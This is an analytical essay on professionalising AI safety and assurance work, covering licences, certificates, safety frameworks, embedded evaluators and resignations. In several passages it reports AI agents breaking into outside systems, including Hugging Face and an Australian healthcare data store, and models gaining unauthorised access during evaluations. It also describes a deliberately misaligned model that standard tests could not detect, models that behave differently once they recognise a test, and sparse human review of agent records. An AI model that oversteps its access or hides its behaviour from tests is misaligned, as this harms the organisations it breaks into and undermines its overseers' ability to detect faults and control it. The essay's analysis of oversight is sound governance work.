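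It is hard to tell how many people hold AI certifications. The 100,000 certifications that the IAPP has awarded cover all its subjects, and most are in privacy.

Certificate holders also do different jobs. Groves and colleagues point out that the IAPP's course suits people who manage AI risks inside their own organisation, while an outside auditor has to verify someone else's claims. An employer who asks only for "a certificate in AI governance" may hire someone who can write a good policy but has never tested a model.

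### A licence for AI engineers

In a 2025 law review article, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposed a much stricter system, in which engineers would need a federal licence to build commercial AI products. A licensing board would decide what counts as AI engineering, set the qualifications and standards, and discipline people who broke them, up to revoking their licences. Sharma would give people from outside the profession as many seats on the board as engineers, and might have a separate agency such as the FTC enforce the standards. Sharma's reason is the record of medical boards, which doctors have used to limit entry to the profession and which are too poorly funded to monitor doctors properly.

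The licence is meant to let engineers refuse orders that would be malpractice. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients a day if care would become substandard. Similarly, if the profession decided that nobody should openly release highly capable models, Meta could not order its engineers to do it. Employers would probably pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, which would give them a financial reason not to give such orders. This addresses the problem of authority more directly than a code or an exam does.

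People harmed by a badly built system could also sue its engineers. Courts usually judge professionals by customary care, which means asking other experts whether a decision was acceptable instead of relying on a jury's common sense. Sharma argues that courts won't treat AI engineers this way until AI engineering has a licensing system with mandatory standards.

A standard of customary care would protect a careful engineer whose system failed anyway. It could also protect careless engineers if their competitors were equally careless. If every large developer tested new models for one week before release, an engineer who did the same would meet the standard, even if a month of testing would have found the fault.

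Sharma also wants one person to answer for the whole system, and cites the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, where a walkway collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people. The main engineer argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own part of the design. The conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed, and ruled that the engineer who sealed the final design was responsible for all of it. For an AI product, one person would be responsible for everything from the choice of training data to the final safety tests.

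The proposal has a gap for the most advanced systems. Sharma would exempt research, because researchers do not offer a product to the public. But one model evaluator told Groves and colleagues they worried about catastrophic risks during internal development, before any release. OpenAI's agents were in the company's own training infrastructure when they began to cooperate, and the engineers running it might not have needed a licence under the proposal. The board could close the gap by defining AI engineering more broadly, but it would then have to license a lot of academic research or find a way to exempt it.

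### A code for safety research

Assurers depend on research into how AI systems fail, and the researchers have no code of their own. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes one with eight principles. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, release their code and data, report unfavorable results, and commission at least one independent team to try to disprove any major safety claim. They could withhold dangerous or confidential material if they listed it, explained why they withheld it, and provided some way to access it.

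The reason for a separate code is that safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even when a user is trying to make it happen, whereas most AI researchers show that a system can do a task and report how well it does on average. If a model behaves well in 99.9 per cent of tests, the remaining 0.1 per cent matters most. Even a perfect score is ambiguous, because a model might behave better when it is being tested.

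Navaie checked ten published papers for signs of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations properly, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and only one was open enough about its materials. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside red-team test of its main claim. Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field.

The sample is too small to show much more than that. If a quarter of all such papers had independent verification, ten papers chosen at random would all lack it about one time in eighteen. The measure is also harsh, because other teams usually try to replicate a result after it is published, when the paper can no longer cite them. Navaie did the coding alone but plans a larger study with a second coder.

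In a separate test on eight papers, the raters' scores had a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.79 means they agreed about 90 per cent of the time. People can therefore apply the code consistently. Their agreement does not show whether papers with high scores are more often right, which matters more.

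Navaie wants the code to make research easier to check, not to certify that any system is safe. Journals, funders and laboratories would have to adopt it. A researcher who ignored it would get a low score, which would matter only if one of them took the score into account.

### Certificates for AI firms

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the approach of ISO 27001 to the risks of the AI that a firm builds or uses. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, adds requirements for the bodies that certify firms to ISO 42001. After the government published its roadmap, UKAS reported that it was developing accreditation for these bodies.

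Several practitioners whom Groves and colleagues interviewed had a low opinion of the standard. Their main complaint was that an auditor checks whether a process exists, not whether it is any good. One auditor said that a firm could meet some of the criteria with very little work or an enormous amount, and that you could "build a Walmart between the two". For example, if one hospital filled in a two-page form about a system that reads X-rays, and another spent three months testing the system on patients of different ages, both would have done an impact assessment.

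Others found the standard too vague because it covers every industry. Two certifiers could interpret it differently for the same bank. Accreditation can ensure that a certifier is competent and impartial, but it can't make the standard stricter.

### Evaluators inside the developers

Two leading American developers have recently let outsiders examine their work from inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups publish independently, though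 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In an early result of this arrangement, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated the acceleration, which an outsider without access could hardly have established. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so readers cannot check much of METR's argument.

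The comparison with bank examiners also overlooks that examiners work for a regulator, and a bank can't ask them to leave. METR and the others have access because the companies agreed to it. Groves and colleagues call an assessor second-party when it has a contract with the firm it assesses, and third-party when it has none. By that definition, OpenAI's assessors are second-party, however independent their opinions are.

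Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an AI body modelled on FINRA. Brokers must register with FINRA, and AI firms would need a similar legal duty, or they could avoid the new body's rules by not joining. A California bill that Groves and colleagues describe would have the state's attorney general certify private organisations to assess AI systems.

| Scheme | Whom it covers | Position in December 2026 | Heaviest penalty |
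|---|---|---|---|
| British code and register | AI assurers who sign up | In preparation | None announced |
| Certificates such as the IAPP's | People who hold one | On sale | Loss of the certificate |
| Sharma's licence | Engineers who build commercial AI | Proposal | Loss of the right to do the work |
| Navaie's code | AI safety researchers | Proposal | A low score |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Firms that ask for certification | In use | Loss of the certificate |
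| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | At work | A critical report |

Only Sharma's proposal would let anyone stop an engineer from building AI for sale, and it is the furthest from adoption.

### What practitioners agree on

Between November 2024 and February 2025, Groves and colleagues, from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed 15 people who audit or evaluate AI, write standards, or run training and certification. The interviewees agreed that assurance should test claims about AI systems and the organisations behind them. They also agreed that it takes technical, legal and risk management knowledge, and that few people have all three. Most preferred a team of specialists to one person with a little of each, which fits poorly with certifying individuals.

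Nearly all the interviewees wanted some form of certification or accreditation, backed by a government or national accreditation body. They disagreed about who should run it and who should write the standards, and on both questions many suggested their own organisation. This is a reason to treat their support for certification with some caution, and Groves and colleagues also note that the interviewees' incentives may be misaligned.

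They also disagreed about whether a poor standard is better than none. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, using a measure called the impact ratio. To calculate it, an auditor divides the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool picks 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the ratio for women is

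24% ÷ 30% = 0.8

A tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1, the best possible result, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the strongest applicants. Some interviewees still thought the law helped to make audits normal. Others feared that weak standards would turn assurance into a formality and discredit the people who do it. The second view is more persuasive where the public is likely to trust the results too much. Groves and colleagues cite a UK poll in which 53 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools already needed certification before sale.

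Most interviewees expected either law or the market to drive the profession. One wanted compulsory annual audits from 2027, because firms prepare when they expect an inspection every year. Many doubted that governments would go that far. Demand from buyers may be growing, since techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* reports that investors now want evidence of assurance and that insurers take it into account. But Groves and colleagues cite evidence that demand for outside assurance has lagged behind supply.

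### The case against

The main objection is that nobody knows enough to write a good exam, which ACM also argued in 1999 against licensing software engineers. Assurers have reasonably established methods for some older kinds of AI, such as systems that rank job applicants. Their methods are much less established for generative models, which can answer the same question differently each time and give noticeably different answers when a user rewords it. One interviewee estimated that the methods for evaluating AI agents, which act on their own, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. Somebody certified on the older systems might know little about the newer ones and not realise it.

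Sharma replies that no profession waited for perfect knowledge. Doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work, and a profession can at least forbid the worst practices. Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard while the field is so new, but Sharma thinks the field's immaturity is the reason to organise it.

The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks, though. Doctors who don't know how a drug works can still give it to a thousand patients and count how many recover. Navaie points out that researchers have no such record for catastrophic AI failures, and no complete list of the ways a system might fail. Sharma's example of a good professional standard, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, took thousands of experts six years, which is longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and December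 2026.

This supports certifying people in particular kinds of work, starting with the kinds that have tested methods. Groves and colleagues recommend something similar, with separate tracks for technical testing, risk management and law. They mention British toxicologists, who recertify every five years, as a model for keeping skills current, but five years is far too long for people who evaluate the most advanced models.

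The second objection is that large firms will take control. One interviewee said that the EU's Digital Services Act had made its audits so demanding that the four biggest accountancy and consultancy firms had taken most of the market. In the British consortium, the more obvious risk comes from certifiers. None of its core members develops AI for a living, but the British Standards Institution sells certification, UKAS charges for accreditation and BCS offers professional qualifications. The government invited them because they know the subject, but they are also likely to gain if the result is more certification.

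Cost could keep small firms out even if nobody intends it. ICAEW reports that the government compared process certification with the approval scheme for cybersecurity products, where the expense and delay put many firms off. The average British assurance company adds about £1.9 million a year to the economy, and most must be smaller than that because a few big consultancies raise the average. If certifying one type of audit cost a hypothetical £50,000, the average company would spend about 2.6 per cent of the value it adds in a year on each type, or 13 per cent if it offered five. The cost would be minor for a large consultancy.

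Individuals face a similar barrier. If a certificate requires experience of real audits, newcomers can't get it until somebody hires them without it, but a certificate without that requirement is weak evidence of ability. One interviewee suggested separate levels for beginners and experienced people, which would help but might not persuade the experienced people to apply. Another said that many experts don't need one more certificate. Groves and colleagues warn that if the best evaluators stay away, employers may come to see the certificate as a sign of inexperience.

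## What does this record predict for AI safety work?

Nobody has yet measured whether a code or certificate changes how people work on AI safety, because the AI schemes are too new. But the older schemes that changed practice shared several features, and some AI schemes have more of them than others.

### Five conditions

Schemes did better when they named a specific action. US agencies had to post a disclosure policy at a specified web address, and an inspector could work out a boiler's highest legal pressure from the thickness of its steel. Responsible Care's auditors, by contrast, checked for a management system, and certification had no detectable effect.

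Independent checking also helped. CISA scanned the agencies' websites itself, and boiler inspectors worked for states or insurers. TRUSTe, which depended on fees from the sites it certified, skipped roughly one recertification in ten.

Norms spread faster when people lose something by ignoring them. Many British firms get Cyber Essentials because they want government contracts, whereas a developer can ignore the ACM code without losing any work.

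Practitioners also need authority inside the firm. A Professional Engineer can refuse to seal a plan, but the Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX for the FAA had managers who could affect their careers.

Finally, somebody has to be able to see the results. Insurers knew how many boilers exploded, but a customer can't see when a supplier has let its security controls lapse.

These conditions come from a small number of cases, and the successful schemes usually met several at once, so it is hard to tell which matter most. A scheme may not need them all. For example, investment advisers who had studied more ethics behaved better without any extra authority. Visible results may also look more important than they are, because researchers can only identify successes they can measure.

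The ratings below are judgements, and they assume that each scheme works as its designers describe.

| Scheme | Specific action | Independent check | Penalty or lost business | Authority inside the firm | Visible results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British code and register | Undecided | Undecided | Only if buyers insist | No | No |
| Personal certificates such as the IAPP's | No | Of the exam, not the work | Only if employers insist | No | No |
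| ISO/IEC 42001 | Mostly no | Partly, by an auditor the firm pays | Only if buyers insist | Partly | No |
| Sharma's licence for AI engineers | Depends on the board | Partly, if the board has the money | Yes | Yes | Partly, through lawsuits |
| FINRA-style body | Partly | Partly, since the industry pays | Yes, once compulsory | No | Partly, through test results |

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes Demis Hassabis's proposal for a FINRA-style body to which companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to deploy a model in the United States. The article compares industry funding to having bond issuers pay for their own credit ratings, a system that lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Evaluators also have weak access today, because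 they see a model only when the company agrees, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time.

A register or licence also has to define who qualifies. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found no consensus on what counts as AI safety research. Many people in the field reserve the term for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer to include any research that aims to reduce harm from AI. Their definition would put someone who tests hiring tools for bias in the same profession as someone who tests whether a model could help build a weapon, and one exam could hardly suit both.

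The table suggests that a licence or a compulsory body like FINRA could change which systems companies release. The other three schemes would mostly change what people know and what firms write down, unless large buyers required them.

### What companies did with earlier promises

AI companies have already made public promises that carry no penalties, which allows a rough test. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024, but nobody monitored whether the companies kept them. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run a copy.

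Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
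|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report unsuitable uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for all the risks listed | 2 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

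This is roughly what we would expect from the older record. Every company described what its model could do, which also helps sell the model. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, by making the teams' assessments part of the pre-launch process.

However, the scores measure disclosure more than conduct, and a company that guards its model weights well may have good reasons not to explain how. The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17 per cent for the commitment on securing model weights, but its results section gives 22.9 per cent. The higher figure can't be right, because 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the other five met at most two of the three indicators, so the average could not exceed 21 per cent.

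Other scores are too generous. Half of the companies make no audio or image models, yet most of them received full marks for promising to label such content. Without that commitment, the overall average falls to about 47 per cent. The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6 per cent of the indicators, a kappa of only about 0.5. The study also has no baseline, so it cannot show whether signing changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent and the other ten companies 41 per cent, but the members may already have been doing more.

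In September 2026 the White House tried again with an Accord on Super Intelligence. It is also voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026).

### Safety frameworks

Companies have made more detailed promises in their safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to train or release, how the company will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies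 could close much of the shortfall without new scientific knowledge.

In the frameworks, companies often write that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development. An auditor cannot find a breach of such a promise. Practitioners made a similar complaint about ISO/IEC 42001.

Companies can also change their commitments. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced the commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the changes to existing commitments that affected what a company had to do, 75 per cent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies were also adding commitments, and counting those additions lowers the share to 48 per cent.

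For eight of the revisions, the company explained what had changed. Readers relying on these explanations could not have identified 64 per cent of the important changes, or 30 per cent if an explanation only had to point to the right group of commitments. For example, Google DeepMind used to define one threshold partly as doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress in AI research. It replaced this with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates" and announced that it had sharpened its definitions.

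Companies also left 70 per cent of weakened commitments unexplained, compared with 52 per cent of strengthened ones. Zhu connects this with decoupling, since a company has more reason to advertise new safeguards than loosened ones. But language models did much of the classifying and all the independent checks on it, and they often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly.

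The evidence on conduct is thinner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the frameworks' effectiveness as uncertain, partly because there are no standardised outside audits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded the companies, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause by themselves if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, so its grades deserve some caution, but anyone can check the finding about pausing by comparing the companies' old and new commitments.

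Law has begun to add penalties. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The sum is small for these companies. Anthropic alone signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, by an estimate cited in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). The law also lets companies weaken a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu found no fall in unexplained changes after the law took effect in January 2026, but with only eight revisions to compare, a modest improvement would be hard to see. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, a specific action that an outsider could check.

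### Who can stop a release?

Responsible AI work in companies has become more like a profession. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of practitioners, found more dedicated roles, more use of guidelines and toolkits, and some staff whose performance targets included documentation. But more than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. Leaders often resisted the work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

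The reviewed studies describe these obstacles much better than they measure them. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The ethics staff usually had friendly colleagues, but they had no authority to require changes before a launch, and product managers controlled the time and money. They relied on persuasion, and some avoided the word "ethics" and presented every problem as a matter of product quality. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, broke up the relationships that persuasion depended on.

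Many people declined to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so the interviews may miss the worst cases as well as people with little to complain about. Most interviewees worked on issues such as fairness, and staff who test frontier models for catastrophic risks may have more influence. Still, the product managers don't seem to be filling the gap. Those interviewed for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* saw themselves as guardrails and often left ethical decisions to managers above them, if anyone raised the issue.

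It is also unclear whether anyone else in the company can block a deployment. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's leaders could override its Safety Advisory Group, and it could not establish which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Stelling and colleagues checked the twelve frameworks for a dedicated executive in charge of risk. Most scored zero, while Anthropic scored 75 per cent.

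Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company name the person who can stop a system, give the date they received that power, and publish a number, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. The company would also report whether anyone had ever used the stop or tested it in front of an outsider. A general statement from the communications department would not be enough. These disclosures would not reveal what a model can do, so a company could start without waiting for its competitors. This is only a proposal, and a named person who depends on the chief executive for a job might still hesitate to use the stop.

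Several studies in the review by Deng and colleagues found that staff got more support when they could point to a regulation. A law that required a named decision-maker might therefore help safety staff more than another certificate would.

### Where the comparison weakens

The older professions had many employers. An investment adviser who leaves a bad firm can take the same qualification to plenty of others, but only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety frameworks, and a researcher who wants to work on the most capable models has to choose among them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, expertise in testing these models has also increasingly moved into private companies. A professional body would struggle to discipline its members against the wishes of the companies that employed most of them. But a small number of companies is easier to inspect, and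 CISA managed to check 101 agencies.

Failures in AI may also be hard to see. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but understood its significance only after an audit in July. Australia's government revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had also hacked into a national store of healthcare data in June, as O'Sullivan reports. OpenAI said it had learned of the breach in August.

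After OpenAI disclosed the first incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Incidents like these are rare, but there may be enough of them to study. Suppose a new norm halves the rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, a researcher would need to expect about 47 incidents without the norm and 23.5 with it, because

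(47 − 23.5) ÷ √(47 + 23.5) ≈ 2.8

At four incidents per 141,000, that means about 1.7 million records in each group. Anthropic's monitoring figures imply that its internal agents produce 50 to 100 million records a week. The incident rate is based on only four cases and may be very different in everyday work than in evaluations. But developers could probably measure whether a norm prevents small incidents, much as factories count minor injuries.

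The largest failures are different. Stelling and colleagues point out that aviation and nuclear power learned from accidents, whereas some AI accidents could be irreversible or global. Models may also conceal what they can do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard tests failed to distinguish ordinary models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers had trained to be misaligned. An assessor can therefore learn less from a good test result than an inspector can from a boiler's pressure gauge.

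Another problem is that standards change slowly. NIST took seven years to change its password advice after studies undermined it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that AI capabilities double about every four months. At that rate, a system would improve eightfold between two annual audits. Slow revision matters less for norms about decisions than for norms about technical methods. A rule that somebody must install security updates doesn't go out of date when the updates change, and a rule that a named person must approve each release would last longer than a list of required tests.

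### When the practitioner is an AI

Codes and exams are designed for work done by people. As of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Pistillo and colleagues. AI led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

People also review very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. That is at most about one in a million of all the records. These figures concern monitoring for bad behaviour and don't show how much code people read. But having a colleague read every change increasingly slows the work. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for people. If that is typical, removing the wait would make a session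 five times as fast, which gives a company a strong reason to drop human approval wherever it can.

Companies have responded by writing norms for the models. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, forbids its models to resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without permission, adopt goals nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, relies more on judgement. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI organised the spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and dropped much of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. That is probably true, but the older record suggests that Microsoft's prohibitions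 will be easier for outsiders to check.

Norms for models have some advantages over norms for people. A developer can train every copy of a model on the same document, whereas most of the professionals in the ACM experiment hadn't known that ACM had a code. Researchers could also repeat the ACM experiment on a model with thousands of identical tasks, giving it the rule in a random half, and observe what it did instead of asking what it would do.

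A model that knows a rule may not follow it. Pistillo and colleagues report that companies still have no reliable way to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Models are also increasingly able to recognise a test and change their behaviour, so an experiment might show only how a model behaves when it detects one. A professional body cannot expel a model, so penalties have to fall on the people who deploy it.

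Pistillo and colleagues found that senior staff still decide whether to start a large training run or release a model. These decisions matter most, so norms for human professionals would do the most good there. But companies expect to hand over the whole research process to AI by 2027 or 2028, which leaves less time than the British consortium and any future licensing board would normally take.

### Resigning and warning the public

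An engineer without the authority to stop a project can still resign or tell the public. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said the companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's stress tests of alignment (whether a model's goals match what people want), stayed. But he put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

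Days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman committed to the same step. Crediting one resignation with this would be wrong, since the summer's break-ins had already alarmed people and Amodei may have been planning the announcement for some time. But the warnings came from people who knew the work, and outsiders could hardly have given them.

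Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). There is a reasonable case for leaving. Skilled researchers are scarce, so their departure makes the companies' work harder. People who give up a well-paid job are also more believable than those who warn the public but keep the salary. For ethics staff, resigning may be the only way to avoid an impossible position. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues left because anyone who spotted a problem close to launch would have had to become a whistleblower without any protection.

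The main objection to resigning is that the company keeps going without its more careful staff. The same objection applies to the investment advisers who left firms where misconduct was common. Hubinger can also learn things inside Anthropic that a former employee cannot.

Refusal has more force in engineering than in AI research because the law binds the replacement too. If a Professional Engineer refuses to seal a dangerous plan, the company must find another licensed engineer willing to risk a licence. When an AI researcher resigns, the company can hire anybody, and it may not need to hire at all. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday, so people supply about 15 per cent of its working days. A day of an agent's work may be worth less than a person's, but departures will matter less to companies as agents improve.

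Resignations therefore seem more useful as a warning than as a way to stop a project, and a group acting together would have more effect than individuals leaving one by one. Staff who stay also need a safe way to speak. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which limits what a former employee may say about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says its plan for outside audits would benefit greatly from strong whistleblower protection.

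A professional body could help by paying legal costs, receiving warnings in confidence and making it a duty to report serious dangers. Members could then tell an employer that they were obliged to report. The British consortium could put such a duty in its code, but the duty would not cover the researchers inside AI companies, who usually learn of a danger first.

### Five predictions

The percentages below are rough estimates of how likely each prediction is to be right.

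1. Unless a law or large buyers require it, fewer than a quarter of Britain's roughly 12,500 AI assurance workers will have joined the professional register by the end of 2028 (85 per cent). Few software engineers sat a licensing exam they didn't need. A register with more than 3,125 members and no such requirement would refute this.

2. ISO/IEC 42001 will do more for paperwork than for safety. In a difference-in-differences study of matched firms, the certificate will reduce AI incidents by less than 10 per cent (70 per cent). Certified safety management seems to reduce lost-time injuries by about that much, and injuries are easier to see and understand. A well-matched study that found a larger fall would refute the prediction. Better recording at certified firms could hide a real improvement, so researchers would need to check for it.

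3. Most of the important changes that developers make to existing commitments in their safety frameworks during 2027 will weaken them (75 per cent). Competition still rewards speed, and the law in California requires an explanation but doesn't forbid the change. If someone repeated Zhu's count and found that half or fewer of these changes were weakenings, the prediction would be wrong.

4. If the United States makes testing by an outside body a condition of deployment, at least one company will publicly delay or alter a frontier model because of the results within two years (65 per cent). Voluntary commitments have seldom given anyone outside a company that power. Two years of compulsory tests without such a case would count against the prediction, unless the body's records showed that companies had been fixing faults before they submitted their models.

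5. Written rules will change the conduct of AI agents more than codes of ethics have changed that of engineers (60 per cent). In an experiment that gives the same model the same tasks with and without a rule, the rule will at least halve violations in ordinary work. The effect will be much smaller where breaking the rule would help the agent finish its task. The prediction would fail if violations hardly changed in ordinary work, or if the rule worked just as well under pressure. The second result would be good news, because deadlines and launch targets are where norms for human engineers have most often failed.
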